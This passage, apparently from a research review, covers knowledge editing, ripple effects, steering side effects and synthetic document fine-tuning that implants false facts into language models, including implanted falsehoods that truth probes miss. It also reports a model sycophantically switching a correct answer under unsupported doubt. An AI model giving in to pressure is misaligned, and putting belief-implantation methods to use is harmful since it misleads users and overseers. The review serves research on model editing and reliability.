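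Later methods try to reduce this overlap. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts the change so that it doesn't alter the values for a large sample of existing keys. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) removes the part of the key that many subjects share, such as whatever marks a word as a name. Restrictions like these protect unrelated facts but probably also make it harder for an edit to reach related facts that the model stores under other names.

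Other facts about the edited subject have the opposite problem, because the edit can change them when it shouldn't. These methods take the key from the last token of the subject's name. In "Alice's father is" and "Alice's mother is", the model processes that token before it reaches "father" or "mother", so both sentences use the same key. If an edit changes Alice's father, the new value has to produce the new father while keeping the same mother. ROME encourages this by penalizing changes to the model's other predictions about the subject, but doesn't guarantee it.

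### Changing Alice's father

Suppose a model correctly names Dana as the mother of Alice and her brother Ben, but wrongly names Bob as their father instead of Carl. A developer edits the model so that it names Carl as Alice's father, and it still names Dana as her mother.

The model's beliefs about the family are now inconsistent. When asked for Carl's children, the model may still leave out Alice, because it looks up the answer under Carl's key, and it may still include her when asked for Bob's. Both answers were also wrong before the edit, so the correction failed to spread but didn't make them worse. If the edit had also replaced Dana with someone else, it would have damaged a fact the model had right.

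Reasoning can get worse too, even if the edit damages no stored fact. Before the edit, the model could infer that Alice and Ben were full siblings, because it gave them the same two parents. Afterwards they share only their mother, so the same inference makes them half-siblings. The model had the right answer because it made the same mistake twice, and correcting one of the mistakes exposed the other. Correcting Ben's father would restore the right answer. (A model that had simply memorized "Ben is Alice's full brother" would not have this problem.)

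An edit causes harm when it raises the model's loss above its starting level, so only damaged facts and worse reasoning count as harm. A related fact that fails to update is a missed benefit. Studies of knowledge editing often average all three outcomes into one score, which makes it hard to tell how often an edit leaves a model worse off.

### Testing for ripple effects

The best-known test is RippleEdits, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote logical rules for 54 relations, such as "sibling" and "capital", to work out which other facts each edit should change. The test questions cover facts at most two steps from the edited one. The researchers scored only successful edits, and only questions that depended on facts the model already knew.

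The table shows their six criteria, using their example of an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores come from a later test by Park and colleagues on 100 edits about popular entities.

| Criterion | Example question | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
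| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | 7.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

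The first four criteria test whether the edit spreads, and the last two test whether it damages facts that should stay the same. AlphaEdit and SUIT correctly answered every question like the one about Prince's other siblings, but only 50% to 60% of questions like the one about his mother.

All three methods scored zero on the Paisley Park type of question. One likely reason is that the question doesn't name Prince. The model must first identify the label's founder, and by then it may have passed the layers that hold the edit. The zero may not apply more widely, though, because scores on this benchmark evidently depend a lot on the model and the set-up. In the 2023 tests, MEMIT scored 21.2% on this criterion with GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. It also scored 100% on aliases, compared with only 13.1% in 2025.

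The original tests covered ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a separate network to produce the weight changes. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66% across models and sets of edits. With GPT-2 XL, the three methods scored between 34% and 39% on relation specificity. Because Cohen and colleagues had already excluded questions the model couldn't answer before the edit, these scores mean the model lost more than 60% of the tested facts about the edited subject.

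They also examined 200 questions that LLaMA-7B got wrong after ROME edits. The model kept its old answer in only 20.5% of them. It avoided answering in 45%, with text such as "a mystery", and gave another wrong or irrelevant answer in the remaining 34.5%. So most failures were new errors, although the sample mixed questions whose answers should have changed with questions whose answers should have stayed the same.

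In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so, but the model also lost its correct answer on 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

### Most of the edits were false

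Half of the edits in RippleEdits insert false facts. One changes Bill Gates's wife to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, who was chosen at random. The popular-entity edits used by Park and colleagues all insert false facts, as do those in CounterFact, another common benchmark.

These benchmarks insert false facts, so they test correction only indirectly. A model scores higher when a false fact spreads to everything it implies, even though more of its answers are then false. It can also be unclear what a false fact implies. Nishi and colleagues ask what should follow if Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, had won basketball's most valuable player award in 1998. Should the model conclude that Miller played for Jordan's team? When a correction is true, such questions can be answered by checking the facts.

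A true fact should also fit better with what the model already knows. If the model had already had the right father for Ben, correcting Alice's would have removed an inconsistency instead of creating one. False edits therefore probably exaggerate the problems of correcting an isolated mistake. They may be a better guide when a model has made several related mistakes, because correcting one then creates a conflict with the others.

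The other half of RippleEdits consists of true facts that were too recent for the models to have learned. These edits also often failed to carry through to related facts. After editing with ROME, LLaMA correctly answered 47.8% of questions like the one about the profession of Prince's sibling. But adding a recent fact is not quite the same as correcting a mistake, since the model may have had no earlier belief to correct.

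### Predicting which facts will move

In the formula for ROME, an edit spreads where keys overlap. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a similar pattern across all of a model's weights. For a question q and answer a, the gradient of P(a | q) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the probability of that answer fastest. For two facts x and y, they calculated

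GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y)).

A small step of size ε along ∇P(a_x | q_x), the gradient of the first answer's probability, changes the probability of the second answer by about ε∇P(a_x | q_x)·∇P(a_y | q_y). Teaching the model the first fact therefore also teaches it the second if the two gradients point the same way, but barely changes the probability of the second answer if they are perpendicular.

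The researchers tested GradSim on RippleEdits, using ROME and MEMIT to edit two language models. Its correlation with how well related facts updated reached 0.85. Some of this correlation may only reflect whether the original edit worked, because the results formed two clusters that the researchers attributed to successful and unsuccessful edits. GradSim showed no significant correlation with changes in facts that should have stayed the same, so it's a better guide to which related facts will fail to update than to which other facts will change by mistake.

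One of their edits changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria. The edited models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The sentence and its negation had very similar gradients, and the edit raised the probability of "Syria" after both. A true correction could presumably backfire in the same way, by making a model more likely to output the new fact's negation.

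The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. The edit's gradient was more similar to the gradient for that wrong answer than to the gradient for "Arabic". In a model trained on both Chinese and English, edits made in one language rarely carried over to the other because the gradients for the same fact in the two languages were nearly unrelated.

These examples show that logical connections don't reliably predict where an edit will spread. A fact and its negation can't both be true, but they share most of their words and probably depend on most of the same weights.

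### When an edit breaks a learned structure

Nishi and colleagues studied damage in a small artificial world, where they could check every fact. It had three rings, each containing the same 2,048 entities in a different random order. For each ring, the model had to learn every entity's first, second, third and fourth neighbor in both directions. That makes 24 relations and 49,152 facts, many of which imply others. For example, if entity 8 comes right after entity 5, then 5 comes right before 8.

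The researchers trained a two-layer language model on random walks through these facts. It recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring, and did about as well on reversed facts it had never seen in training. It also answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in a new way. Its internal representations of the entities formed a ring when plotted, so the model had apparently learned the rings themselves.

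To measure how much an edit disturbed this arrangement, they calculated the distance between every pair of entities' representations, before the edit (D₀) and after it (D₁). The distortion is

R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖,

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is zero if no distance changes.

The researchers then used ROME to insert false neighbors. The table shows the effect on facts about one of the other rings, which the method was supposed to protect. The distance is the number of places between the old answer and the new one on the edited ring.

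| Distance between old and new answer | Distortion | Change in recall (percentage points) | Change in two-step inference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | −1.9 | −5.3 |
| 2 | 20.84 | −66.7 | −71.2 |
| 3 | 25.32 | −75.5 | −78.7 |
| 4 | 27.28 | −75.4 | −78.9 |

Moving an answer by one place did little damage, but moving it by two destroyed most of the model's knowledge. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. They argue that the new fact doesn't fit anywhere on the ring, so forcing it in distorts the rest of the ring.

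The researchers also corrected facts that the model had learned wrongly, which is much closer to what a developer does when fixing a mistake. On average, one such correction lowered recall by about 22 percentage points, including on the two rings unrelated to the corrected fact, so the model lost roughly 10,000 other facts. Accuracy on two-step inference fell by 30 to 32 points.

Some corrections left the ring intact and reduced accuracy only slightly, while others flattened it. Across these edits, how much an edit distorted the ring accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. The editing method also mattered. With MEMIT, a correction lowered recall on the other two rings by only about 7 points. Both methods added the same kind of true facts, so much of the damage must have come from how the method wrote them into the weights.

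Results from the small model probably exaggerate the problem. The model represented each of its 2,048 entities with only 24 numbers, so their keys must have overlapped heavily. In a larger model, a single edit usually does much less damage. To look for the same effect in Llama 3 8B, the researchers used MEMIT to insert 36 false facts about the calendar, such as "August is eight months after January." As the false answers moved further from the true ones, the model's scores on a general reasoning test gradually fell, and the ring formed by its representations of the months became more distorted.

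Editing can damage a model's factual knowledge without damaging its reasoning as much. Park and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, then tested it on facts about other subjects that it had known beforehand. It still got 28% of them right after MEMIT, 31% after AlphaEdit and 74% after SUIT. Yet its average score on six general language tests fell only from 63.4 to between 60.8 and 63.0. A developer who checked only the general tests would have missed the damage to the model's knowledge.

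The number of separate changes to the weights also mattered. When the researchers made the same 1,000 edits one at a time, the model edited with MEMIT scored zero even on the edited facts.

### Editing related facts together

If the trouble comes from changing Alice's father but not Ben's, one solution is to change both. ChainEdit, a 2025 method, uses logical rules to find facts that follow from an edit and then edits those too. This is the language-model counterpart of spreading a correction across related concepts.

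Huang and colleagues go further and also list nearby facts that should stay the same. For each fact i that should change, their method looks for a value v_i to write under the key k_i. It chooses all of these values together by minimizing

Σ_i −log P(o_i | v_i) + α Σ_i (1 + d_i)‖v_i − Wk_i‖² + β Σ_{i<j} g_ij‖v_i − v_j‖².

The first term rewards values that make the model give the right new answers o_i. The second penalizes large changes, more heavily when d_i is high, meaning that the key closely resembles that of a fact to be preserved. In the third, g_ij is large when two edited facts have similar keys. Giving similar keys very different values would require a large change to the weights, so this term keeps the values closer together. The method then checks whether the chosen values would produce the intended answers, and cancels the edit if too many would not.

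The method's test used 839 edits to facts about popular entities, made one batch after another. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. Every method received the same lists of related facts, and refused edits still counted in the scores.

| Method | Edit succeeds | Logical generalization | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 55.7% |
| AlphaEdit with ChainEdit | 98.9% | 62.7% | 55.6% |
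| Joint optimization, no refusals | 98.9% | 66.4% | 66.5% |
| Joint optimization | 96.2% | 72.1% | 72.4% |

Adding ChainEdit's related facts alone helped only a little. Choosing the values jointly improved both the spread of the edit and the preservation of other facts. Refusing some edits raised each measure by about six more points, even though the method refused only 3.7% of them. A refused edit can't spread to related facts, so the gain presumably came from avoiding edits that would have damaged the results of other edits.

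Even the best version failed more than a quarter of the time on both measures. It also needs someone to supply the new values of the related facts. Huang and colleagues generated these values with logical rules and a language model, and when they checked the lists for 200 edits, 92.5% had no errors. Such lists are easy to make for family relationships, which follow strict rules, but would be much harder to make for a belief such as "this user is trustworthy", which affects a model's other beliefs in less definite ways.

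### Putting the correction in the prompt

A simpler approach is to state the new fact in the prompt. The model can use the fact like any other part of its input, and its stored knowledge is undamaged because the weights don't change. Cohen and colleagues tested this by putting a sentence beginning with "Imagine that" before each question. On the popular-entity edits, LLaMA scored 57.2% for logical generalization, compared with 22.0% using ROME, and 78.0% for relation specificity, compared with 20.6%. When LLaMA failed, it usually declined to answer.

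The drawback of stating a fact in the prompt is that the model may treat it as a supposition. Slocum and colleagues used prompts to persuade Llama 3.3 70B of false facts, and the model applied them in related tasks. But it often abandoned them when told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against them. A model might abandon a true correction less often, because an opponent would have a weaker case against it.

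Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train this tendency away. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about invented facts, where each document stated its fact at the start. They then gave the model facts it had not trained on and measured how often it acted on a fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model still abandoned a fact when challenged more often than models trained on documents about that specific fact.

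### Training on documents about the fact

Slocum and colleagues got the deepest changes from synthetic document fine-tuning. They wrote a description of a world in which the new fact is true, including its background and consequences, and used a language model to turn it into 40,000 varied documents, such as news stories and textbook pages. They then trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

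The researchers used document training to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, and compared the results with prompting and AlphaEdit. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. After document training, the model used the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven and took it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. AlphaEdit mostly failed on tasks like these, even though the researchers had split the description of the false fact into separate statements and edited in each one.

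The trained model also defended most of its new beliefs in debate, and giving it more time to reason made little difference. The exceptions were beliefs that contradict basic knowledge, such as the false law of gravity. Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones generally classified the implanted fact as true and the fact it replaced as false. Stricter probes, trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods, detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones.

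Facts taught through document training probably carry through to related facts so well because the documents also state many of the consequences. The model learns these along with the main fact, so the training isn't really a partial correction. Slocum and colleagues found that models used a fact much more widely after training on varied documents than after training on paraphrases of the same description.

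Zhao and colleagues found in *From Style to Facts* that models struggled to use fine-tuned knowledge in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples. They also found that knowledge generalized much better from questions and answers than from documents.

Document training can also introduce new problems. In a small experiment described in the LessWrong post *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a linear probe separated true statements from false ones less accurately in a model trained on false facts than in one trained on neutral information. The drop in accuracy extended to statements about other subjects.

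Sutradhar and Roger found a related problem when they trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents about one false fact each. They asked each copy to classify three groups of things as real or fictional: 24 real things, 24 famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and 24 names the researchers had made up. The copies became much worse at telling the real from the fictional, but their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The model that had trained on many facts, each stated in the prompt, kept most of this ability to tell real from fictional. This suggests that a model can learn from a lot of false text without losing that ability if the training ties each falsehood to its prompt. Documents about a true correction wouldn't teach the model anything false, so they might do less of this damage, but neither study tested that.

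## Does steering one direction change only one belief?

Steering changes activations instead of weights, but its effects can spread as those of a weight edit do. A weight edit also affects other facts whose keys overlap with the edited one, and a steering vector affects anything that later layers read from the directions it changes. Steering a medical model toward "this patient is in danger" might also make it wordier, or quicker to warn that any patient is in danger.

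Steering one direction can go wrong in two ways. It may disturb a belief that was already correct, which makes the edit imprecise, or it may correct one belief and leave a related one wrong, which is the danger in partial correction. To show the second, an experimenter would correct one variable, find that the output gets worse, then correct the related variable as well and find that the output recovers. Labelled concepts make this experiment possible because their true values are known. Steering researchers seem not to have run it on language models, where nobody has true values for the related variables, so their results mostly concern edits that are imprecise or too strong.

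### What a steering vector picks up

A steering vector v is usually the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of examples, such as true answers and false ones. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the common methods differ mainly in how many contrasting examples they use and where they read the activations. The simplest method subtracts one prompt's activation from another's. Other methods average over many pairs, work on individual attention heads, or take the direction along which the differences vary most.

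Subtraction cancels only what the two sets share. Suppose that truth, length and topic each contribute to the activation along their own directions, t, l and m. Then

v = d_t t + d_l l + d_m m,

where each d is the average difference between the two sets in that respect. If the true answers are longer, d_l isn't zero, and steering toward truth also steers toward length.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created steering vectors that mixed a concept with a topic. For each of ten concepts, they compared training examples that had a natural mix of topics with an equally large set in which about 90% came from one topic. Each vector was the average activation for one concept minus the average for all the concepts. With the skewed examples, its cosine similarity to the topic direction reached 0.849, where 1 means the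 same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, followed instructions and read fluently. The score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed examples. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, but this required topic labels, which researchers often don't have.

Building a steering vector by comparing a model's successes with its failures can cause a similar problem. If most of the failures are cases where the model should have answered "yes", the vector will partly point toward "yes", as *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains. Steering may then seem to improve the model's reasoning when it has only made "yes" answers more common.

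Researchers can't always balance the examples. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), they wanted separate vectors for warmth and sycophancy, but hardly any of their examples were warm without also being sycophantic. The direction also depends on how the prompts are written. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven styles of training prompt and found distinct directions for the same behavior, even though the vectors worked about equally well. So a vector that changes a behavior isn't necessarily *the* direction in which the model represents it. In the same study, vectors were more reliable when the differences between pairs of examples pointed the same way.

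### How pushing one direction moves another

Adding a vector changes each activation h to h + αv, so the shift is the same whatever the model already represents. Projection removes the part of h that lies along a direction u. If u has length 1, the result is h − (h·u)u, so the size of the edit depends on the input. The component along u is then always zero, which may not be the true value.

An invented example shows how either edit can affect a second direction. Suppose activations have two dimensions, u = (1, 0) is the direction for giving in to pressure, and w = (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for updating on evidence. Their cosine similarity is 0.6. Later layers measure each tendency by the dot product of its direction with the activation. Input A has the activation (2, 1), and input B has (0.5, 2).

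| Edit | A: pressure | A: evidence | B: pressure | B: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Subtract 2u | 0 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.7 |
| Project out u | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Subtract 2.5 × (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.9 |

Subtracting 2u is the right amount for input A but overshoots on input B, where the model showed little sign of giving in before the edit. Projection avoids the overshoot. Both edits lower the evidence reading by 0.6 for every unit they take off the pressure reading.

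The last row uses only the part of u that is perpendicular to w, which is u − 0.6w = (0.64, −0.48), or (0.8, −0.6) after scaling to length 1. The evidence readings stay the same, but the push has to be 25% longer to lower the pressure readings as much as before. If the cosine similarity were 0.9, the push would have to be 2.3 times as long.

Overlap between two directions doesn't always cause a side effect. If later layers measured the evidence tendency with (0, 1.25) instead of w, moving one unit along w would still raise the reading by one, but subtracting u would not change it. Side effects depend on how the rest of the model uses the activation, and the angle between two steering vectors is only a rough guide to that.

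In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how four language models give in to unsupported doubt and how they update on evidence. In one example, a model correctly answered that Brendan Canty was a musician, then switched to "poet" when the user questioned the answer without giving any evidence. In another, a model correctly changed its answer after reading a reference note. Ma and colleagues measured the average change in activations that each kind of feedback produced. The cosine similarity between the two changes was usually around 0.6 and ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets.

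They then tried 36 steering settings on TruthfulQA, looking for ones where the model gave in no more often than before and updated on evidence more often. Only 5 settings met this standard with the original directions, and 10 did after they made the directions perpendicular. In the best setting for Llama 3.1 8B, the model gave in 9.4 percentage points less often and updated up to 4.5 points more often.

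Fine-tuning could be much less selective. Training the same model to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset made it give in 32.9 points less often, but also reduced its justified updates by about 50 points. Suppressing the bad tendency did harm because the training was imprecise and damaged the model's tendency to make justified updates instead of leaving it in place.

Making directions perpendicular can also weaken steering. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the vectors for extraversion and openness had a cosine similarity of 0.682, and forcing all the personality vectors to be perpendicular made steering substantially less effective. But the overlap isn't always a serious problem. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model toward nervousness increased its carelessness only 18% as much as its nervousness.

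### Trying to correct missed emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, came closest to testing whether an internal edit can correct a language model's wrong judgment. They used 400 short patient cases, of which 144 involved a hazard such as a drug interaction or suicide risk. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, a US public health insurance program. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). Yet a probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an ROC-AUC of 98.2%, where chance is 50%.

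The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. They measure different things, and the keyword search used to score the model's replies missed some warnings. A refined search raised the detection rate to 72.9%. The physician-written half also contained 132 of the 144 hazards, so a probe that detected only where a case came from would already have an ROC-AUC of about 83%.

The researchers tried four methods. The first used Steerling-8B, a language model that had detected 51 of the 144 hazards and has a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. For each case, they overwrote the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard. The other three methods edited Qwen. In one, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 3,695 features associated with hazards, then set the top 20 to their average level in detected hazards. The last two, which the researchers call activation patching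 and truthfulness separator vector steering, both added the average difference in activations between detected and missed hazards, but at neighboring layers.

The table gives the results alongside those of random edits of the same kind. The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written hazards.

| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken | Random edit: fixed, broken |
|---|---|---|---|
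| Concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85, 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79, 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
| Activation patching, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
| Separator vector, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79, 7 of 65 |
| Separator vector, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | none reported |

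Editing the hazard concepts was no better than editing random ones. Basu and colleagues report that their best edit was setting the hazard concepts to zero, a strange way to correct a missed hazard. Setting them to the high values typical of detected hazards gave similar results, fixing 19 misses and breaking 24 correct detections.

These edits may have done little more than make the model answer again. Steerling detected 36% of the physician-written hazards. If it had answered each case again at random, with the same 36% chance of detecting a hazard, it would have fixed 36% of its misses and broken 64% of its correct detections. The random edits fixed 31% and broke 62%. Almost all of the model's concept scores were near zero before any edit, so it presumably based its answers on other information.

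The autoencoder edits changed no answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edits. The autoencoder may instead have been poor, since it learned from only 400 cases and used about 1,455 features to describe each token.

The separator vector contained useful information. A weak push along it fixed as many cases as it broke, as did a weak push in a random direction. At a strength of 5, the separator vector fixed 10 more cases than it broke, while a random direction fixed 3 and broke 9. At a strength of 10, the separator vector fixed 15 more than it broke, but 76% of the missed hazards remained.

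Even this result is hard to interpret as a correction. All the patients used to build the vector were in danger, so it points from hazards the model missed to hazards it flagged. It could make the model more likely to flag every patient, in danger or not, and the counts in the table leave out false alarms among the 256 benign cases. The researchers also tested the vector on the same 144 hazards they used to build it, which probably made it look more effective.

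If the probe is reliable, Qwen already represented most of the hazards accurately, and the edits failed to make it act on that information. The study doesn't show that Qwen missed any hazard it had previously detected because a related belief stayed wrong.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) found damage more specific to the edited direction. Liu had Llama 3.1 8B answer a set of medical exam questions ten times each, and looked at questions it usually got right but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning, which Liu calls overthinking. A probe distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. But none of 29 ways of steering against these failures improved the model's accuracy on 1,273 questions.

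About 88% of the overthinking direction overlapped with a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones in general. Steering along that shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Erasing the failure direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. The model therefore seems to also use the failure direction to answer correctly, which makes erasing it imprecise. The random comparison suggests that the strength of the erasure wasn't the problem.

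Strong steering can still do damage by itself. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) steered a small model toward using the text in its prompt. At a strength of 20, this helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none. At a strength of 40, the disturbance to the model's predictions was about four times as large, and its accuracy on questions it had to answer from memory fell from 31.6% to 28.2%.

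### Forecasting side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects across 67 behaviors, including thoroughness, concision and refusal. The researchers built a steering vector for each behavior in each of three open-weight models. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behavior. The researchers applied each of these vectors at five strengths, and another language model scored the resulting text from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors.

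On average, steering one behavior significantly changed 22 to 33 others. These changes were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of steering strengths, and the largest in the smallest model exceeded one point. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. The researchers used only strengths at which the text stayed coherent, so overly strong steering doesn't explain the side effects.

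Most of these effects followed a few patterns. One pattern, a shift toward more elaborate or more terse responses, accounted for about 64% of the variation. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) similarly attributes unintended effects to a small set of directions that several behaviors share.

The side effects between two behaviors often depended on which one was steered. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like this. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors can't predict this difference, because it is the same whichever vector is used. Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity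 explained 23%. A vector nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction can therefore still change how often a model refuses.

Ong and colleagues made better forecasts using only ordinary, unsteered text. They trained a probe r_j to recognize each behavior j from activations at a later layer. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts those activations from the ones at the steered layer. Their forecast for the effect of steering behavior i on behavior j is

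(Wv_i)·r_j.

Wv_i estimates what the steering vector becomes at the later layer. The forecast can differ in the two directions because a behavior's steering vector and its probe are different vectors, like w and (0, 1.25) in the earlier example.

Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction of change right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at ranking effects by size. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, while measurements repeated on different prompts had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.91 with each other. Knowing which behaviors tend to change under steering predicted the largest effects better than the method did.

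These side effects are changes in behavior, not necessarily errors. A user may be glad that a more thorough model also discloses more uncertainty. The study is strong evidence that steering is imprecise, but it can't show how often the imprecision makes answers worse.

In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models to reduce social bias. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning confines a model's activations to fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviors overlap more.

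### Steering several features at once

If one vector mixes several concepts, researchers can try to separate them, as *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) does with a sparse autoencoder. Steering every feature associated with the desired behavior isn't necessarily best, just as correcting more concepts isn't necessarily safer than correcting one.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that steering many features could work less well than steering one. They studied questions where the model ignored a passage in the prompt that contradicted what it had learned. An existing method steers a large batch of features whose activity correlates with following the passage. In two layers of Gemma-2-9B, some single features changed more answers than the whole batch. Most of the other features had weak effects,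 but sometimes ranked above the most useful feature by correlation.

The features also influenced one another. Zhang and colleagues steered each one separately and recorded which others became more active, then looked for features that many others activated. Their final method steers these features in the layer where they have the most effect, along with related features in earlier layers. For Gemma, it used only eight features and worked better than any of them alone. Across models and datasets, its accuracy averaged 18% higher than that of the best method that steers a large batch of features.

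The eight features worked better together, so correcting more variables can help if they are the right ones. But the larger batch's failure isn't evidence about the effect of leaving correlated beliefs in place, because the smaller edits left more features untouched and did better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to noise from redundant features. Differences in steering strength may also have contributed, since a method that steers only a few features has to push each one harder.

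The features seem to determine whether the model trusts the passage, rather than being separate beliefs about the world. In these tests, the researchers had replaced the true answer in each passage with a different one, so an edit counted as successful if it made the model give the replacement answer. Like many knowledge-editing benchmarks, these tests measure control over the model more directly than correction of its mistakes.

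### Recovery during steering

The parts of a model that steering leaves unchanged can also counteract the edit. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering continued.

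Such recoveries were rare. The 70-billion-parameter model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, and four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 responses. These figures count only recoveries stated explicitly in the response, so they may miss others. An instruction to stop and get back on track raised the 70-billion-parameter model's rate to 14.8%.

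Reading its own irrelevant text was apparently enough to make the model restart its answer, even if it didn't detect the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic response, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Continued steering made recovery harder. In a comparable test, the steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped.

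Some internal features also contributed to recovery. Twenty-six features responded differently to relevant and irrelevant answers, and setting them all to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting random features with similar activity to zero had no such effect.

In these experiments, the question and the rest of the model's state moved the model back toward a good answer after a bad edit. They could also undo a good edit. If a developer corrects one belief but the surrounding text still reflects the old mistake, the model may treat the corrected answer as the error and return to its original one. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test this, but they warn that the model can't distinguish helpful from harmful steering.

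## Is the damage done by the correction or by an unnatural internal state?

When a partial correction makes a model's output worse, there are two likely reasons. The values left uncorrected may still be wrong, so the model computes a bad output from a mix of right and wrong values. Or the new value and the old ones may form a combination that never occurs in ordinary use, and the later layers may handle it badly because they were never trained on it. The remedy for the first problem is to correct more variables, and the remedy for the second is to use an edit that leaves the model in a state closer to those of ordinary use, or to train the later layers on partly corrected states.

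In the XOR construction of Verghese and colleagues, the readout decodes one variable by comparing it with another. Every combination of values is common, so unfamiliarity can't explain the harm. Often, though, a partial correction creates a combination that is both partly wrong and rare. This happens, for example, when a model's scores for "black crown" and "black throat" nearly always agree, both are wrong, and only one is corrected. Correcting the other score removes both problems, so a recovery after full correction doesn't show which one caused the harm.

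### Matching a network to an algorithm

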